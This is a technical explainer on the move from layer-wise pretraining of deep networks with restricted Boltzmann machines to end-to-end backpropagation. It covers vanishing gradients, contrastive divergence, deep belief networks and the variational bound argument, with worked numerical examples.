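# From layer-wise pretraining with restricted Boltzmann machines to end-to-end backpropagation in deep networks

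## What training a deep network involves, and why it usually failed before 2006

Layer-wise pretraining trains a deep neural network one layer at a time, usually on unlabeled data, so that training of the whole network starts from useful weights. From 2006 until the early 2010s it was the standard way to train a network with more than one or two hidden layers. Researchers typically built the layers from restricted Boltzmann machines, which are probabilistic models with one visible and one hidden layer of units. Within a few years they learned to start from random weights instead and adjust all the layers together by backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how the error changes with each weight. Restricted Boltzmann machines then largely fell out of use.

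By 2006, backpropagation had been around for decades and worked well on small networks. Deeper networks were harder to train, and simple arithmetic explains much of the difficulty.

### Units, layers and weights

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds its own constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total to produce its output. A common activation function before 2006 was the sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), an S-shaped curve that maps any total to a number between 0 and 1.

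The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer produces the answer, and the layers in between are hidden. In a fully connected network, every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer below. Researchers have not agreed on how many layers make a network deep. Schmidhuber (2014) asked experts and got no conclusive answer, as he reports in his historical survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*. In the experiments of 2006 and 2007, a network with three hidden layers was already considered deep.

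Training a network means finding good weights. In supervised learning, every example has a label, such as the digit shown in an image, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from that label. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, so training can use only regularities in the inputs, for instance by making the network reproduce its input.

The usual training method is gradient descent. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Each update subtracts from every weight its gradient multiplied by a small number, the learning rate. Bengio (2012) warns in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* that if the learning rate is too large, the average loss goes up instead of down. In practice, each update uses the gradient averaged over a small block of examples, called a mini-batch.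 One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

Training aims to lower the loss on the training examples, but the goal is good performance on new ones, and Bengio stresses that there is no hard guarantee that a low training loss will produce it. Researchers therefore report both training error, measured on the examples used to set the weights, and test error, measured on examples kept out of training. A high training error means that the search for weights went badly or that the network is too small for the job. A low training error with a high test error means that the network fits its training data in a way that does not carry over to new examples. Much of the later argument about pretraining depended on telling these two failures apart.

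Many of the experiments used MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The images come from two collections of NIST, the US standards institute. The collection written by Census Bureau employees is much cleaner and easier to read than the other, according to *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*, a description on the site of Idiap, a Swiss research institute. The makers of MNIST shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a field of 28 by 28. A network for MNIST thus has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and ten outputs, one per digit. One percentage point of test error is 100 misread digits, and Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, consider differences of more than 0.1 points statistically significant. MNIST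 is easy by the standards of image recognition, so claims that rest on it alone call for some caution.

### Backpropagation through three units

A simple example is a chain of three sigmoid units without biases. The input is 1. The first unit multiplies it by a weight of 0.5, and the second and third units each multiply the previous unit's output by a weight of 1. The label is 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the third unit's output and the label.

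The forward pass runs from input to output. The first unit produces σ(0.5) = 0.622, the second σ(0.622) = 0.651, and the output unit σ(0.651) = 0.657. The loss is ½ × (0.657 − 1)² = 0.0588.

The backward pass runs from the output back toward the input and uses the slope of the sigmoid at each unit, which is h(1 − h) for a unit with output h. At the output unit, the slope is 0.657 × 0.343 = 0.225. Multiplying it by the difference between output and label, −0.343, gives −0.0772. This is the unit's error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's total input. The gradient of a weight is the error signal of the unit it leads into times the input that the weight multiplies. For the last weight, the gradient is −0.0772 × 0.651 = −0.0503.

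To move down a layer, multiply the error signal by the weight it passes back through (here 1) and by the slope of the unit below (0.227). The second unit's error signal comes out at −0.0176. One more step of the same kind gives −0.0041 for the first unit. With a learning rate of 1, the update subtracts each gradient from its weight:

| Unit | Weight before | Output | Slope | Error signal | Gradient of weight | Weight after |
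|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.235 | −0.0041 | −0.0041 | 0.504 |
| Second | 1.000 | 0.651 | 0.227 | −0.0176 | −0.0109 | 1.011 |
| Output | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.225 | −0.0772 | −0.0503 | 1.050 |

(The entries are rounded, so their products can be off in the last digit.) A second forward pass with the new weights produces 0.665 instead of 0.657, and the loss falls from 0.0588 to 0.0561. Training repeats this many thousands of times over many examples.

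In a full-sized network, a hidden unit usually feeds several units above it, so its error signal is the sum of their error signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight, with the total then multiplied by the hidden unit's slope. The backward pass still takes only about as much computation as the forward pass, which makes the method practical. A network for MNIST with three hidden layers of 500 units has about 900,000 weights, and finding the gradient by nudging them one at a time would take about 900,000 forward passes.

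Schmidhuber traces the efficient form of backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied the algorithm to neural networks in 1981, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular.

### The vanishing gradient

In the table, the gradient of the first weight is about a twelfth of the gradient of the last, even though the chain is only three units long. Each step back multiplied the error signal by one weight and one slope. The sigmoid is steepest where the total input is 0, the output is ½ and the slope is ½ × (1 − ½) = 1/4. In five layers of sigmoid units, the slopes alone therefore multiply the error signal by at most (1/4)^5 = 1/1024, and in ten layers by less than one millionth. This shrinking of the error signal on its way back is called the vanishing gradient.

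Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis, written in German, contained the first formal analysis of the vanishing gradient problem. *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (1998) set out the argument in English. It concerns recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in at the next time step. The error therefore has to pass back through every time step, and each one acts like another layer. Along any one path, the error signal is multiplied at each step by a weight times the slope of the unit's activation function. If every such factor is smaller than 1 in size, the signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

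Larger weights do not reliably make up for the small slopes. A weight of 4 exactly cancels a slope of 1/4, but a larger weight also tends to enlarge the unit's total input, which pushes the unit towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope is close to zero. A unit in that state is called saturated, and almost no gradient passes through it. For a unit with no bias and a single input of 1, a weight of 1 multiplies the gradient by about 0.20. A weight of 4 multiplies it by only 0.07, because the slope has dropped to 0.018, and a weight of 10 multiplies it by less than 0.0005. The largest factor any weight can give in this case is about 0.22.

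Real layers are less constrained than that. A bias can hold a unit's total near zero even when its weights are large, and signals arrive by many paths. Hochreiter notes that the contributions of different paths can have opposite signs and cancel, so adding units raises the expected size of the signal but doesn't guarantee a larger one. If the factors are mostly larger than 1, the signal instead grows exponentially and the updates become unstable. Backpropagation through many layers needs factors that stay close to 1, which later researchers partly achieved by carefully choosing the scale of the random starting weights.

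Raising the learning rate does not help, because it multiplies every gradient by the same factor and leaves the ratio between the gradients in the lower and upper layers unchanged. In the three-unit chain, a learning rate high enough to move the first weight as far as the last one moved before would move the last weight twelve times too far. Hochreiter points out that the problem is worst early in training, because starting weights are normally well below 4.

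A simple memory task from the same article shows how quickly the shrinking error signal becomes a problem. A recurrent network reads a sequence and has to predict the last symbol, which is the same as the first. With a gap of four steps, a standard gradient method learned the task in up to 78% of trials. With a gap of ten steps, it never did, even after five million training sequences. A network with long short-term memory, a design whose special units pass the error back at constant strength, learned the task across a gap of 100 steps in every trial, after about 5,000 sequences. This is fairly strong evidence that the shrinking signal was what prevented learning across longer gaps.

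When a layered network fails to train, the weights in its lower layers may hardly change from their starting values, or its units may saturate, with outputs that stay near 0 or 1 whatever the input. The loss can still look normal, because the upper layers may keep learning on their own.

### The record of deep networks before 2006

According to Schmidhuber, most applications in the late 1980s used few hidden layers because extra ones often brought no measurable benefit. Many practitioners took comfort in the theorem that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy.

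A shallow network may need many more parameters than a deep one to compute the same function. Bengio and colleagues give the example of parity, which is whether the number of ones among d binary inputs is odd. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of d² parameters to compute it, while a network with about log d layers needs on the order of d. For some other functions the gap is exponential. These savings were a good reason to try to train deep networks.

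Before 2006, it was commonly believed that nobody could train deep networks, at least with fully connected layers. Bengio and colleagues report that deep networks had generally turned out "not better, and often worse" than networks with one or two hidden layers, and they cite Tesauro (1992), *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*. That paper doesn't support the claim, because Tesauro tested no network with more than one hidden layer. He trained networks to play backgammon against themselves, and compared networks with no hidden layer to networks with a single hidden layer of up to 40 units. More hidden units generally meant better play. Bengio and colleagues also remark that the failure of deep networks was a negative result, which people seldom published.

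De Villiers and Barnard (1993) provide some more direct evidence in *Backpropagation neural nets with one and two hidden layers*. They trained networks of both depths on many artificial data sets and found the deeper ones more prone to end in bad local minima, which are poor solutions that no small change of the weights improves. The best networks of each depth were about equally good. These results fit the belief, though a network with two hidden layers is hardly deep.

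Bengio and colleagues later provided a cleaner comparison as a baseline in their experiments. On MNIST, starting from random weights, a network with three hidden layers had a test error of 2.4%, against 1.9% for a network with one. Both misclassified only 0.004% of the training images. The deeper network therefore fit its training data but did worse on new digits, which suggests that the vanishing gradient was not the whole explanation.

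Convolutional networks were the exception. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained them by backpropagation, and similar networks were in commercial use in the 1990s. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a patch of 5 by 5 pixels needs only 25 weights, while a fully connected unit on MNIST needs 784. Sharing weights does not change the slope of the sigmoid, but it leaves far fewer weights to learn, and these networks were only about five layers deep.

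Training a deep network in stages also had precedents, though none changed common practice. Schmidhuber lists an eight-layer network, grown layer by layer with regression, that Alexey Ivakhnenko described in 1971, and a stack of autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) that Dana Ballard proposed in 1987. He adds his own stack of recurrent networks from 1991, which he pretrained without labels. He admits to a bias towards his own group's work, but the dates show that the idea existed before 2006.

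### From 2006 to 2015

- 2006: Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh train a deep belief network, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, one layer at a time.
- 2007: Bengio and colleagues get similar results with autoencoders in place of the Boltzmann machines.
- 2010: Plain backpropagation on graphics processors breaks the MNIST record. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio publish a new rule for scaling random starting weights.
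- 2011: Rectified linear units, which output zero or their total input, train well in deep networks without pretraining.
- 2012: Convolutional networks win contests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- 2013: Ilya Sutskever and colleagues train deep networks from random weights with carefully tuned momentum, a running average of past updates.
- 2014: Schmidhuber observes that most contest-winning networks have used supervised backpropagation with no unsupervised stage.
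- 2015: Normalization layers, which rescale activations during training, and residual connections, which let signals bypass a block of layers, take networks past 100 layers.

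## Training a single layer without labels: the restricted Boltzmann machine

Because of the vanishing gradient, an error signal weakens as it travels down from the output. The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) avoids this problem by training a layer on its own inputs, without that signal. An RBM models how probable each possible input is. After training on handwritten digits, it should give high probability to images that look like digits and low probability to the rest. During training, its hidden units learn to detect useful features, such as pieces of pen stroke.

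### The general Boltzmann machine

The RBM is a simplified version of the Boltzmann machine, which Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski trained on small artificial problems in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985). Each unit in a Boltzmann machine is either on (1) or off (0), and turns on with probability σ(x), where x is its total input and σ is the sigmoid function. Any two units may be connected, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. Visible units hold the data, and the remaining units are hidden.

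Each configuration, or pattern of on and off units, has an energy, a number that is lower when units joined by positive weights are on together. If the units keep updating for long enough, the network reaches equilibrium and its configurations follow the Boltzmann distribution from physics, in which a configuration's probability is proportional to e^(−energy).

The learning rule compares how often two connected units are on together when the visible units are fixed to training examples and when the whole network runs freely. The weight between them changes in proportion to the difference. The rule needs only the behaviour of those two units, so nothing has to pass back through the layers.

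However, both measurements require a network at equilibrium, and getting there is slow. In the smallest test by Ackley and colleagues, two groups of four visible units had to communicate through two hidden units. The network had to settle 16 times in each learning cycle. The median run needed 110 cycles to find four distinct codes for the hidden units, and the longest needed 1,810. With groups of eight visible units and three hidden units, the median was 1,570 cycles, and four of the 20 runs never found all eight codes.

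Larger networks take even longer to settle, especially once the weights have grown. Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, adds that the learning signal is very noisy even at equilibrium, because it is the difference between two sampled averages. The Nobel Committee for Physics (2024), in *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, describes the general machine as theoretically interesting but initially of limited practical use.

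### Removing the connections within a layer

An RBM keeps only the connections between its visible and its hidden layer. Paul Smolensky introduced the design in 1986, under the name harmonium. For visible states v_i and hidden states h_j, the energy is

E(v, h) = −Σ_i a_i v_i − Σ_j b_j h_j − Σ_i,j v_i h_j w_ij

where a_i and b_j are the biases and w_ij is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j. The joint probability of a visible and a hidden pattern is

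p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z

The normalizing constant Z, or partition function, is the sum of e^(−E(v, h)) over every possible pair of patterns. It makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an image, p(v), is the sum of p(v, h) over all hidden patterns.

Once the visible pattern is fixed, the energy splits into separate terms, one for each hidden unit. The hidden units are then independent of each other, and Z cancels out, as Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) derive step by step in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine and Deep Belief Network*. The same holds in the other direction, which gives two simple formulas:

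p(h_j = 1 | v) = σ(b_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij)

p(v_i = 1 | h) = σ(a_i + Σ_j h_j w_ij)

A single parallel step therefore produces an exact sample of the hidden states for a training image, whereas the general machine needed many steps. A sigmoid unit in an ordinary network computes the same formula as the first one above, although here the result is a probability. Because the formula is the same, the weights of a trained RBM can later serve as the starting weights of a layer in a deep network.

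In *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012) acknowledge that the restriction removes many of the computational properties that make general Boltzmann machines interesting. Still, an RBM with enough hidden units can approximate any distribution over binary patterns as closely as desired, according to theorems cited in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026).

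### The likelihood gradient and its expensive term

Training adjusts the weights to raise the log probability of the training examples, known as the log-likelihood. For one example v, the gradient is

∂ log p(v) / ∂w_ij = ⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_model

The angle brackets mark averages. Since v_i h_j is 1 only if both units are on, each term measures how often the two are on together, which is loosely a correlation. The first term is measured with the visible units set to the example, and the second while the model generates patterns by itself. Following this gradient makes the data more probable and patterns that the model overproduces less probable.

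The first term takes little computation, because the hidden probabilities follow directly from the formula above. The second is an average over all configurations. In an RBM with 784 visible and 500 hidden units, the visible layer can be summed out algebraically, but that still leaves a sum over 2^500 hidden patterns, or about 3 × 10^150 terms.

The alternative is to sample. Alternating Gibbs sampling starts from a random pattern and updates all the hidden units, then all the visible units, then the hidden units again, and so on. The resulting sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that each state depends only on the one before, and it eventually produces patterns with the probabilities the model assigns them. This can take very many steps, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton (2005), in *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, note that no foolproof test exists for whether a chain has reached equilibrium.

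Even perfect samples can vary so much that they obscure the gradient, because they come from all over the distribution. The amount of variation also depends on the weights, which tend to drift toward values where the variation is low. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, compares this to sand on a vibrating sheet of tin, which gathers in the places that stay still. In a Boltzmann machine, Salakhutdinov and Hinton found that these low-variation weights leave each hidden unit almost always on or almost always off.

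### Contrastive divergence

Hinton's solution in the 2002 article was to start the chain at a training example and stop after one full step. One version of the procedure, for a mini-batch of examples, is:

1. Set the visible units to a training example.
2. Compute the probability of each hidden unit being on, and sample its state.
3. From the sampled hidden states, compute the visible probabilities and sample a new visible pattern, the reconstruction.
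4. Compute the hidden probabilities again, this time from the reconstruction.
5. For each weight, multiply the visible state in the example by the hidden probability from step 2. Subtract the same product for the reconstruction, using the hidden probability from step 4.
6. Average these differences over the mini-batch, multiply by the learning rate and add the result to the weights. The biases follow the same rule, with single units in place of pairs.

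This is CD-1, and CD-n uses n steps of Gibbs sampling instead of one. If the model matched the data, a step of the chain would leave the distribution of patterns unchanged, so any systematic drift away from the data in the first step shows where the model is wrong. The reconstruction also stays close to its example, so much of the sampling noise cancels in the subtraction. Hinton likens this to matched pairs of patients in a clinical trial.

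The name refers to the quantity that the procedure approximately minimizes. Let P0 be the distribution of the data, P1 that of the one-step reconstructions and P∞ that of the model at equilibrium. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) measures how far a distribution Q is from P, and is zero only if they are identical. Maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing KL(P0‖P∞). Contrastive divergence is the difference

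KL(P0‖P∞) − KL(P1‖P∞)

The subtraction cancels the intractable average over P∞, leaving the correlation on the data, the correlation on the reconstructions, and a third term that arises because changing the weights also changes P1. CD-1 ignores this third term. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) shows that, compared with the likelihood gradient, CD-1 omits the contribution of every later step of the chain.

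### One update by hand

Suppose an RBM has two visible and two hidden units. The weight between visible unit 1 and hidden unit 1 is 1, as is the weight between visible unit 2 and hidden unit 2. The other two weights and all biases are 0. The learning rate is 0.1, and the training example is (1, 0).

The hidden probabilities are σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose the sampled hidden state is (1, 0). The visible probabilities are then also 0.731 and 0.5. Suppose the sampled reconstruction is (1, 1). Both hidden units now have a total input of 1, so both hidden probabilities are 0.731.

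The first visible unit is on in both the example and the reconstruction, so its weights change by 0.1 × (0.731 − 0.731) = 0 and 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.731) = −0.023. The second visible unit is off in the example and on in the reconstruction, so both of its weights change by 0.1 × (0 − 0.731) = −0.073.

The reconstruction wrongly turned on the second visible unit, so the update weakens that unit's connections to both hidden units, making them less likely to turn it on. The update also slightly weakens the connection between the first visible unit and the second hidden unit, because that hidden unit was more active on the reconstruction than on the data.

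There are only four visible patterns, so the exact probabilities are easy to compute. With the biases left at zero, the update raises the probability of the training example (1, 0) from 22.7% to 24.2% and lowers that of the reconstruction (1, 1) from 42.3% to 40.3%.

The update depends on the random draw. From the same hidden state, the reconstruction (1, 0) was as likely as (1, 1) and would have changed nothing. The table compares the update above with the average update over all possible draws and with a step along the exact likelihood gradient.

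| Weight | This draw | Average CD-1 update | Exact gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visible, first hidden | 0.000 | +0.024 | +0.026 |
| First visible, second hidden | −0.023 | +0.007 | +0.008 |
| Second visible, first hidden | −0.073 | −0.040 | −0.042 |
| Second visible, second hidden | −0.073 | −0.045 | −0.048 |

A single draw can get the sign wrong, but the average is within 10% of the exact step. This agreement depends on the weights being small and breaks down when they are large.

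### How good the approximation is

Hinton tested the effect of ignoring this term on 100,000 random RBMs with eight visible and four hidden units, which are small enough for exact calculation. An update almost always reduced the contrastive divergence. In a separate set of 1,000 such networks, an update lowered the likelihood of the data in only two.

Small errors could still add up over a whole training run. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton therefore compared the weights that CD-1 and exact maximum likelihood converge to. They showed that these differ for almost every data distribution, but usually by very little. They suggest using contrastive divergence for most of the training and a short run of maximum likelihood at the end. However, their models had only a few dozen weights, and the bias was largest for distributions that give many patterns almost no probability. Real images have this kind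 of distribution, so the bias may be larger for models trained on them.

Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved that the CD-1 update is not the gradient of any function. CD-1 therefore lacks gradient descent's guarantee that sufficiently small steps will lower a loss. They also constructed an artificial penalty on the weights that makes CD-1 cycle forever.

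The method worked in practice. Hinton trained an RBM with 500 hidden units on 8,000 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, in ten hours on a 500 MHz workstation. Many of the hidden units learned to detect local features, some of which looked like pieces of strokes. He also trained a separate model for each digit and combined their scores to classify new images. The error rate was 1.1%, compared with 5.1% for a simple method that copies the label of the most similar training image. However, he chose the network sizes by their results on the test images, so the 1.1% is somewhat too low.

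### Choosing the settings

Contrastive divergence leaves a lot to the user's judgement. Hinton's *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010) records what the Toronto group had learned from experience.

In the guide, the weights start at random values around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The hidden biases start at 0. The bias of a visible unit starts at log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of training examples in which that unit is on. Without this visible bias, early training uses the hidden units to learn how often each visible unit is on.

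The learning rate should make a typical update about a thousandth of the size of the weights. If the rate is much too high, the reconstruction error usually rises sharply and the weights may explode. Lowering the rate nearly always reduces the reconstruction error, but part of that drop comes from reduced noise, and learning usually becomes slower in the long run.

**Batch size.** Hinton recommends mini-batches of 10 to 100 examples. For data with a few equally common classes, such as digits, the ideal mini-batch often contains one example of each class. He considers very large batches a serious mistake because a batch ten times larger does not allow a learning rate ten times higher, so the weights move less for the same amount of computation.

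**Sampling steps.** CD-1 is good enough for an RBM whose hidden units will serve as features for another layer, because it makes them keep most of the information in the input, which matters more for this purpose than accurate probabilities. For a good model of the data itself, Hinton recommends persistent contrastive divergence, which keeps a set of chains running throughout training instead of restarting them at training examples. Each chain moves on by a step or so after every update. This method needs a lower learning rate and starts more slowly, but ends with significantly better models than CD-1 or even CD-10.

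**Binary or Gaussian visible units.** Binary units suit black-and-white images. Ordinary photographs and speech need real-valued visible units, usually linear units with Gaussian noise. The easiest way is to rescale every input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then reconstruct it as its bias plus the weighted input from the hidden units, without adding noise. The learning rate has to be 10 to 100 times lower than with binary units, since nothing limits how large a reconstructed value can get. Hinton suspects that some failures in the literature came from setting the learning rate too high.

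The hidden states in step 2 must be sampled as 0 or 1. If a hidden unit used its probability instead, it would pass a precise number to the visible layer, when it should pass at most one bit. For the reconstruction, the guide uses probabilities, whereas the worked example used a sample. Using probabilities reduces the sampling noise and probably does no harm in pretraining.

### Why a falling reconstruction error proves little

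The reconstruction error, the squared difference between the examples and their reconstructions, is easy to compute, so most programs print it during training. The advice in Hinton's guide is "Use it but don't trust it." The error depends not only on how well the model fits the data but also on how fast the Gibbs chain mixes, meaning how quickly it moves away from its starting point. If the chain hardly moves, the error is low even for a bad model, because each reconstruction is almost identical to its example.

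An extreme case shows how this happens. Suppose the two-by-two RBM has weights of 20 in place of the 1s, the same zeros, and a bias of −10 on every unit. Each hidden unit copies its visible unit, and each visible unit copies it back, with an error probability of σ(−10), or about 0.00005, per copy. The example (1, 0) is reconstructed correctly 99.98% of the time. But the model gives all four visible patterns the same probability, 25%, as an untrained model might.

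CD-1 cannot repair this model because, when the reconstruction is perfect, the two products in step 5 cancel and the weights do not change. Yet the exact gradient for the weight between the first visible and first hidden unit is large, about 0.5. On average, the chain takes around 5,500 steps to change even one visible unit.

As the weights grow during training, the Gibbs chain mixes more slowly. With few sampling steps, the likelihood can then start to fall even while the reconstruction error looks fine. This is hard to detect in a large RBM, because its likelihood is intractable to compute. One test for slow mixing is to run long chains from several different examples. If each chain still resembles its starting point after many steps, mixing is slow, and a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the model is good. It helps to penalize large weights mildly and to increase the number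 of sampling steps as training goes on.

Persistent chains can get stuck too, but training tends to free them because each update raises the energy of the patterns they are stuck in, until they move on. After training a good RBM this way, Salakhutdinov and Hinton fixed its weights and found that the chains mixed extremely slowly, so good learning doesn't prove that the chains mix fast.

Hinton suggests several better checks:

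- Plot the probability of every hidden unit on every example in a mini-batch. The picture should look random. A continuous line across it points to a hidden unit that is always on or always off, or to an example that activates unusually many or few units.
- Compare the average free energy of training examples with that of held-out ones. The free energy of an example is −log p(v) without the constant log Z, and it is cheap to compute. Z cancels in the comparison, and a widening gap means that the model is overfitting.
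- Estimate Z with annealed importance sampling, a method that moves gradually from a simple distribution to the model's own. This gives an estimate of the actual probability of held-out data.

### Where RBMs are still used

RBMs once had many uses of their own, including modelling documents, speech and human motion. Salakhutdinov and Hinton report that the two best systems for predicting Netflix film ratings both included several RBMs.

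Much of the interest in RBMs today comes from physics, where systems of two-state units with an energy are familiar. *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines* (2025) trains RBMs to reproduce the Boltzmann distribution of a magnetic material, whose atoms act as small magnets pointing up or down. Theorists also use RBMs as a test case for how networks learn. In one common set-up, which *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* reviews, one RBM generates the data and another learns from them, so theorists know the right answer in advance.

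Elsewhere, RBMs serve as small, convenient generative models. *Fermionic Born Machines* (2025), a paper on quantum generative models, also trains RBMs, using persistent contrastive divergence from the Python library scikit-learn. *Investigating Conditional Restricted Boltzmann Machines in Regime Detection* (2025) applies a variant of the RBM to financial markets.

Slow mixing is still a research problem. *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines* (2026) covers a special case where the chain mixes fast, and *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) proposes a different rule for moving the chain during training.

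## Stacking the layers and fine-tuning the whole network

An RBM learns one layer of features. In 2006, Hinton and colleagues built a deep network by training one RBM on top of another and then adjusting the whole stack together. They gave a mathematical argument that each added layer improves the model, although the argument did not cover the networks they trained.

### The stacking procedure

For a network with three hidden layers, the procedure is:

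1. Train an RBM on the training examples by contrastive divergence.
2. Freeze its weights, run every training example through it and compute the probabilities of its hidden units.
3. Treat these probabilities as data and train a second RBM on them.
4. Freeze the second RBM and train a third on its hidden probabilities.
5. Fine-tune all the layers together, starting from the weights found so far.

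The layer-by-layer training is called "greedy" because each step fixes one layer's weights without regard to later layers. Vanishing gradients cannot affect training until fine-tuning begins.

A second RBM can learn dependencies between the first RBM's hidden units, which are independent of each other for a given image but not across a whole data set. *Learning layers of features by stacking RBMs*, a set of course notes by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, gives an example with four hidden units. One image turns them on with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and another with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Averaged over the two images, each unit is on half the time. If the units were independent, the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) would occur 6% of the time. It occurs 33% of the time because the first two units tend to be on together. (The notes give 21.5% because of an arithmetic error.)

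The resulting model is a deep belief network (DBN). Although it consists of Boltzmann machines, it is not one itself, because only the top two layers keep the two-way connections of an RBM. To generate an image, a program runs Gibbs sampling in the top RBM for a long time and then passes the result down, one layer at a time. The upward connections in the lower layers serve only to infer hidden states from an image.

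### Explaining away

Networks with downward connections are normally hard to train. Improving the weights from hidden causes to data requires inferring which causes were probably active for each example, which is difficult because the causes interact.

Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a house that can jump because of an earthquake or a truck hitting it. Each cause is a unit with a bias of −10, which makes it e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely to be off than on. A third unit represents the jump, with a bias of −20 and a weight of 20 from each cause. With neither cause present, the odds of a jump are e^(−20). With one cause present, the total input is 0 and the house jumps half the time.

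If the house has jumped, it is extremely unlikely that there was no cause or that an earthquake and a truck coincided. The remaining explanations, an earthquake alone and a truck alone, are equally likely, so each cause has a probability of about 50%, while the probability of both together is about 1 in 22,000. Evidence of an earthquake therefore removes the reason to suspect a truck, an effect known as explaining away. A method that treated the two causes as independent would wrongly assign a probability of 25% to both together and 25% to neither.

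With hundreds of hidden units, working out the exact probabilities of all the combinations is intractable. Sampling them is possible but usually very slow.

### An RBM as an infinitely deep network

An RBM does not have this difficulty. Hinton and colleagues explain why by rewriting it as a directed network with infinitely many layers. Copies of the visible and hidden layers alternate, and every pair of neighbouring layers uses the same weights, which are called tied weights.

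To generate an image, this network starts in a random state infinitely far up and samples each layer from the one above. These are the same steps as alternating Gibbs sampling in an RBM, so the images at the bottom follow the RBM's equilibrium distribution.

The layers above the first hidden layer define its prior, the probability of each hidden pattern before any image is known. With tied weights, the correlations in this prior exactly cancel those that explaining away produces. Hinton and colleagues call this a complementary prior. In the house example, it would make earthquakes and trucks tend to occur together, just strongly enough to offset the way one rules out the other.

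The rewriting also yields the learning rule. Since the same weight occurs between every pair of layers, its gradient is a sum of contributions from all of them:

⟨h⁰(v⁰ − v¹)⟩ + ⟨v¹(h⁰ − h¹)⟩ + ⟨h¹(v¹ − v²)⟩ + …

Here v and h are the states of the two units that the weight connects, and the superscripts count the copies from the bottom up. Nearly everything in the sum cancels, leaving ⟨v⁰h⁰⟩ − ⟨v^∞h^∞⟩, the likelihood gradient of an RBM. Stopping the sum after two terms gives CD-1.

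Training the bottom RBM is the same as training an infinitely deep network with all its weights tied. Freezing that RBM and training another on top unties the bottom layer's weights from the rest, so the upper layers can learn a better prior.

### The variational bound

The argument that a better prior improves the whole model uses a lower limit on the log probability of an example, called a variational bound:

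log p(v) ≥ Σ_h Q(h|v) [log p(h) + log p(v|h)] − Σ_h Q(h|v) log Q(h|v)

The sums run over all patterns h of the first hidden layer. The layers above determine the prior p(h), and p(v|h) is the probability of generating the image v from the pattern h. Q(h|v) is the distribution over h that the upward weights give for v. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the true distribution of h given v, so the sides are equal when Q matches the true distribution.

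The argument for a second layer runs as follows:

1. After the first RBM has been trained, its upward weights give the exact Q, and the two sides are equal.
2. Freezing the first RBM fixes Q(h|v) and p(v|h), so only log p(h) can still change.
3. If the second RBM starts with the weights of the first, turned upside down, it assigns every hidden pattern the same p(h) as before.
4. Maximum likelihood training of the second RBM on patterns drawn from Q raises the average of log p(h), and with it the bound.
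5. The log probability of the data started out equal to the bound and can never be below it, so it must now be higher than at the start.

The two-by-two RBM from the previous section can serve as a check. Before any update, with two weights of 1 and everything else at 0, it gives the training example (1, 0) a probability of 22.7%. Suppose (1, 0) is the only training example, and a second RBM learns the distribution of the hidden patterns perfectly. The bound then corresponds to a probability of 24.2%, but the actual probability is 25.7%, because the frozen upward weights no longer infer the hidden states exactly.

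This inexactness weakens the argument for a third layer, because the bound no longer equals the log probability when that layer's training begins. The bound still rises, but the log probability may fall. Hinton's earlier conference paper on the same method, *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, states the guarantee for the log probability itself, while the 2006 article states it only for the bound.

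The proof also relies on three conditions, and the MNIST network of 2006 met none of them:

| Condition | Why the proof needs it | The MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| All layers have the same size | The new RBM can then take over the weights of the one below | 784 inputs, then 500, 500 and 2,000 hidden units |
| The new RBM starts from those weights | Adding it leaves the model unchanged at first | Impossible with these layer sizes |
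| Training follows the true likelihood | Each step then raises the average of log p(h) | Contrastive divergence |

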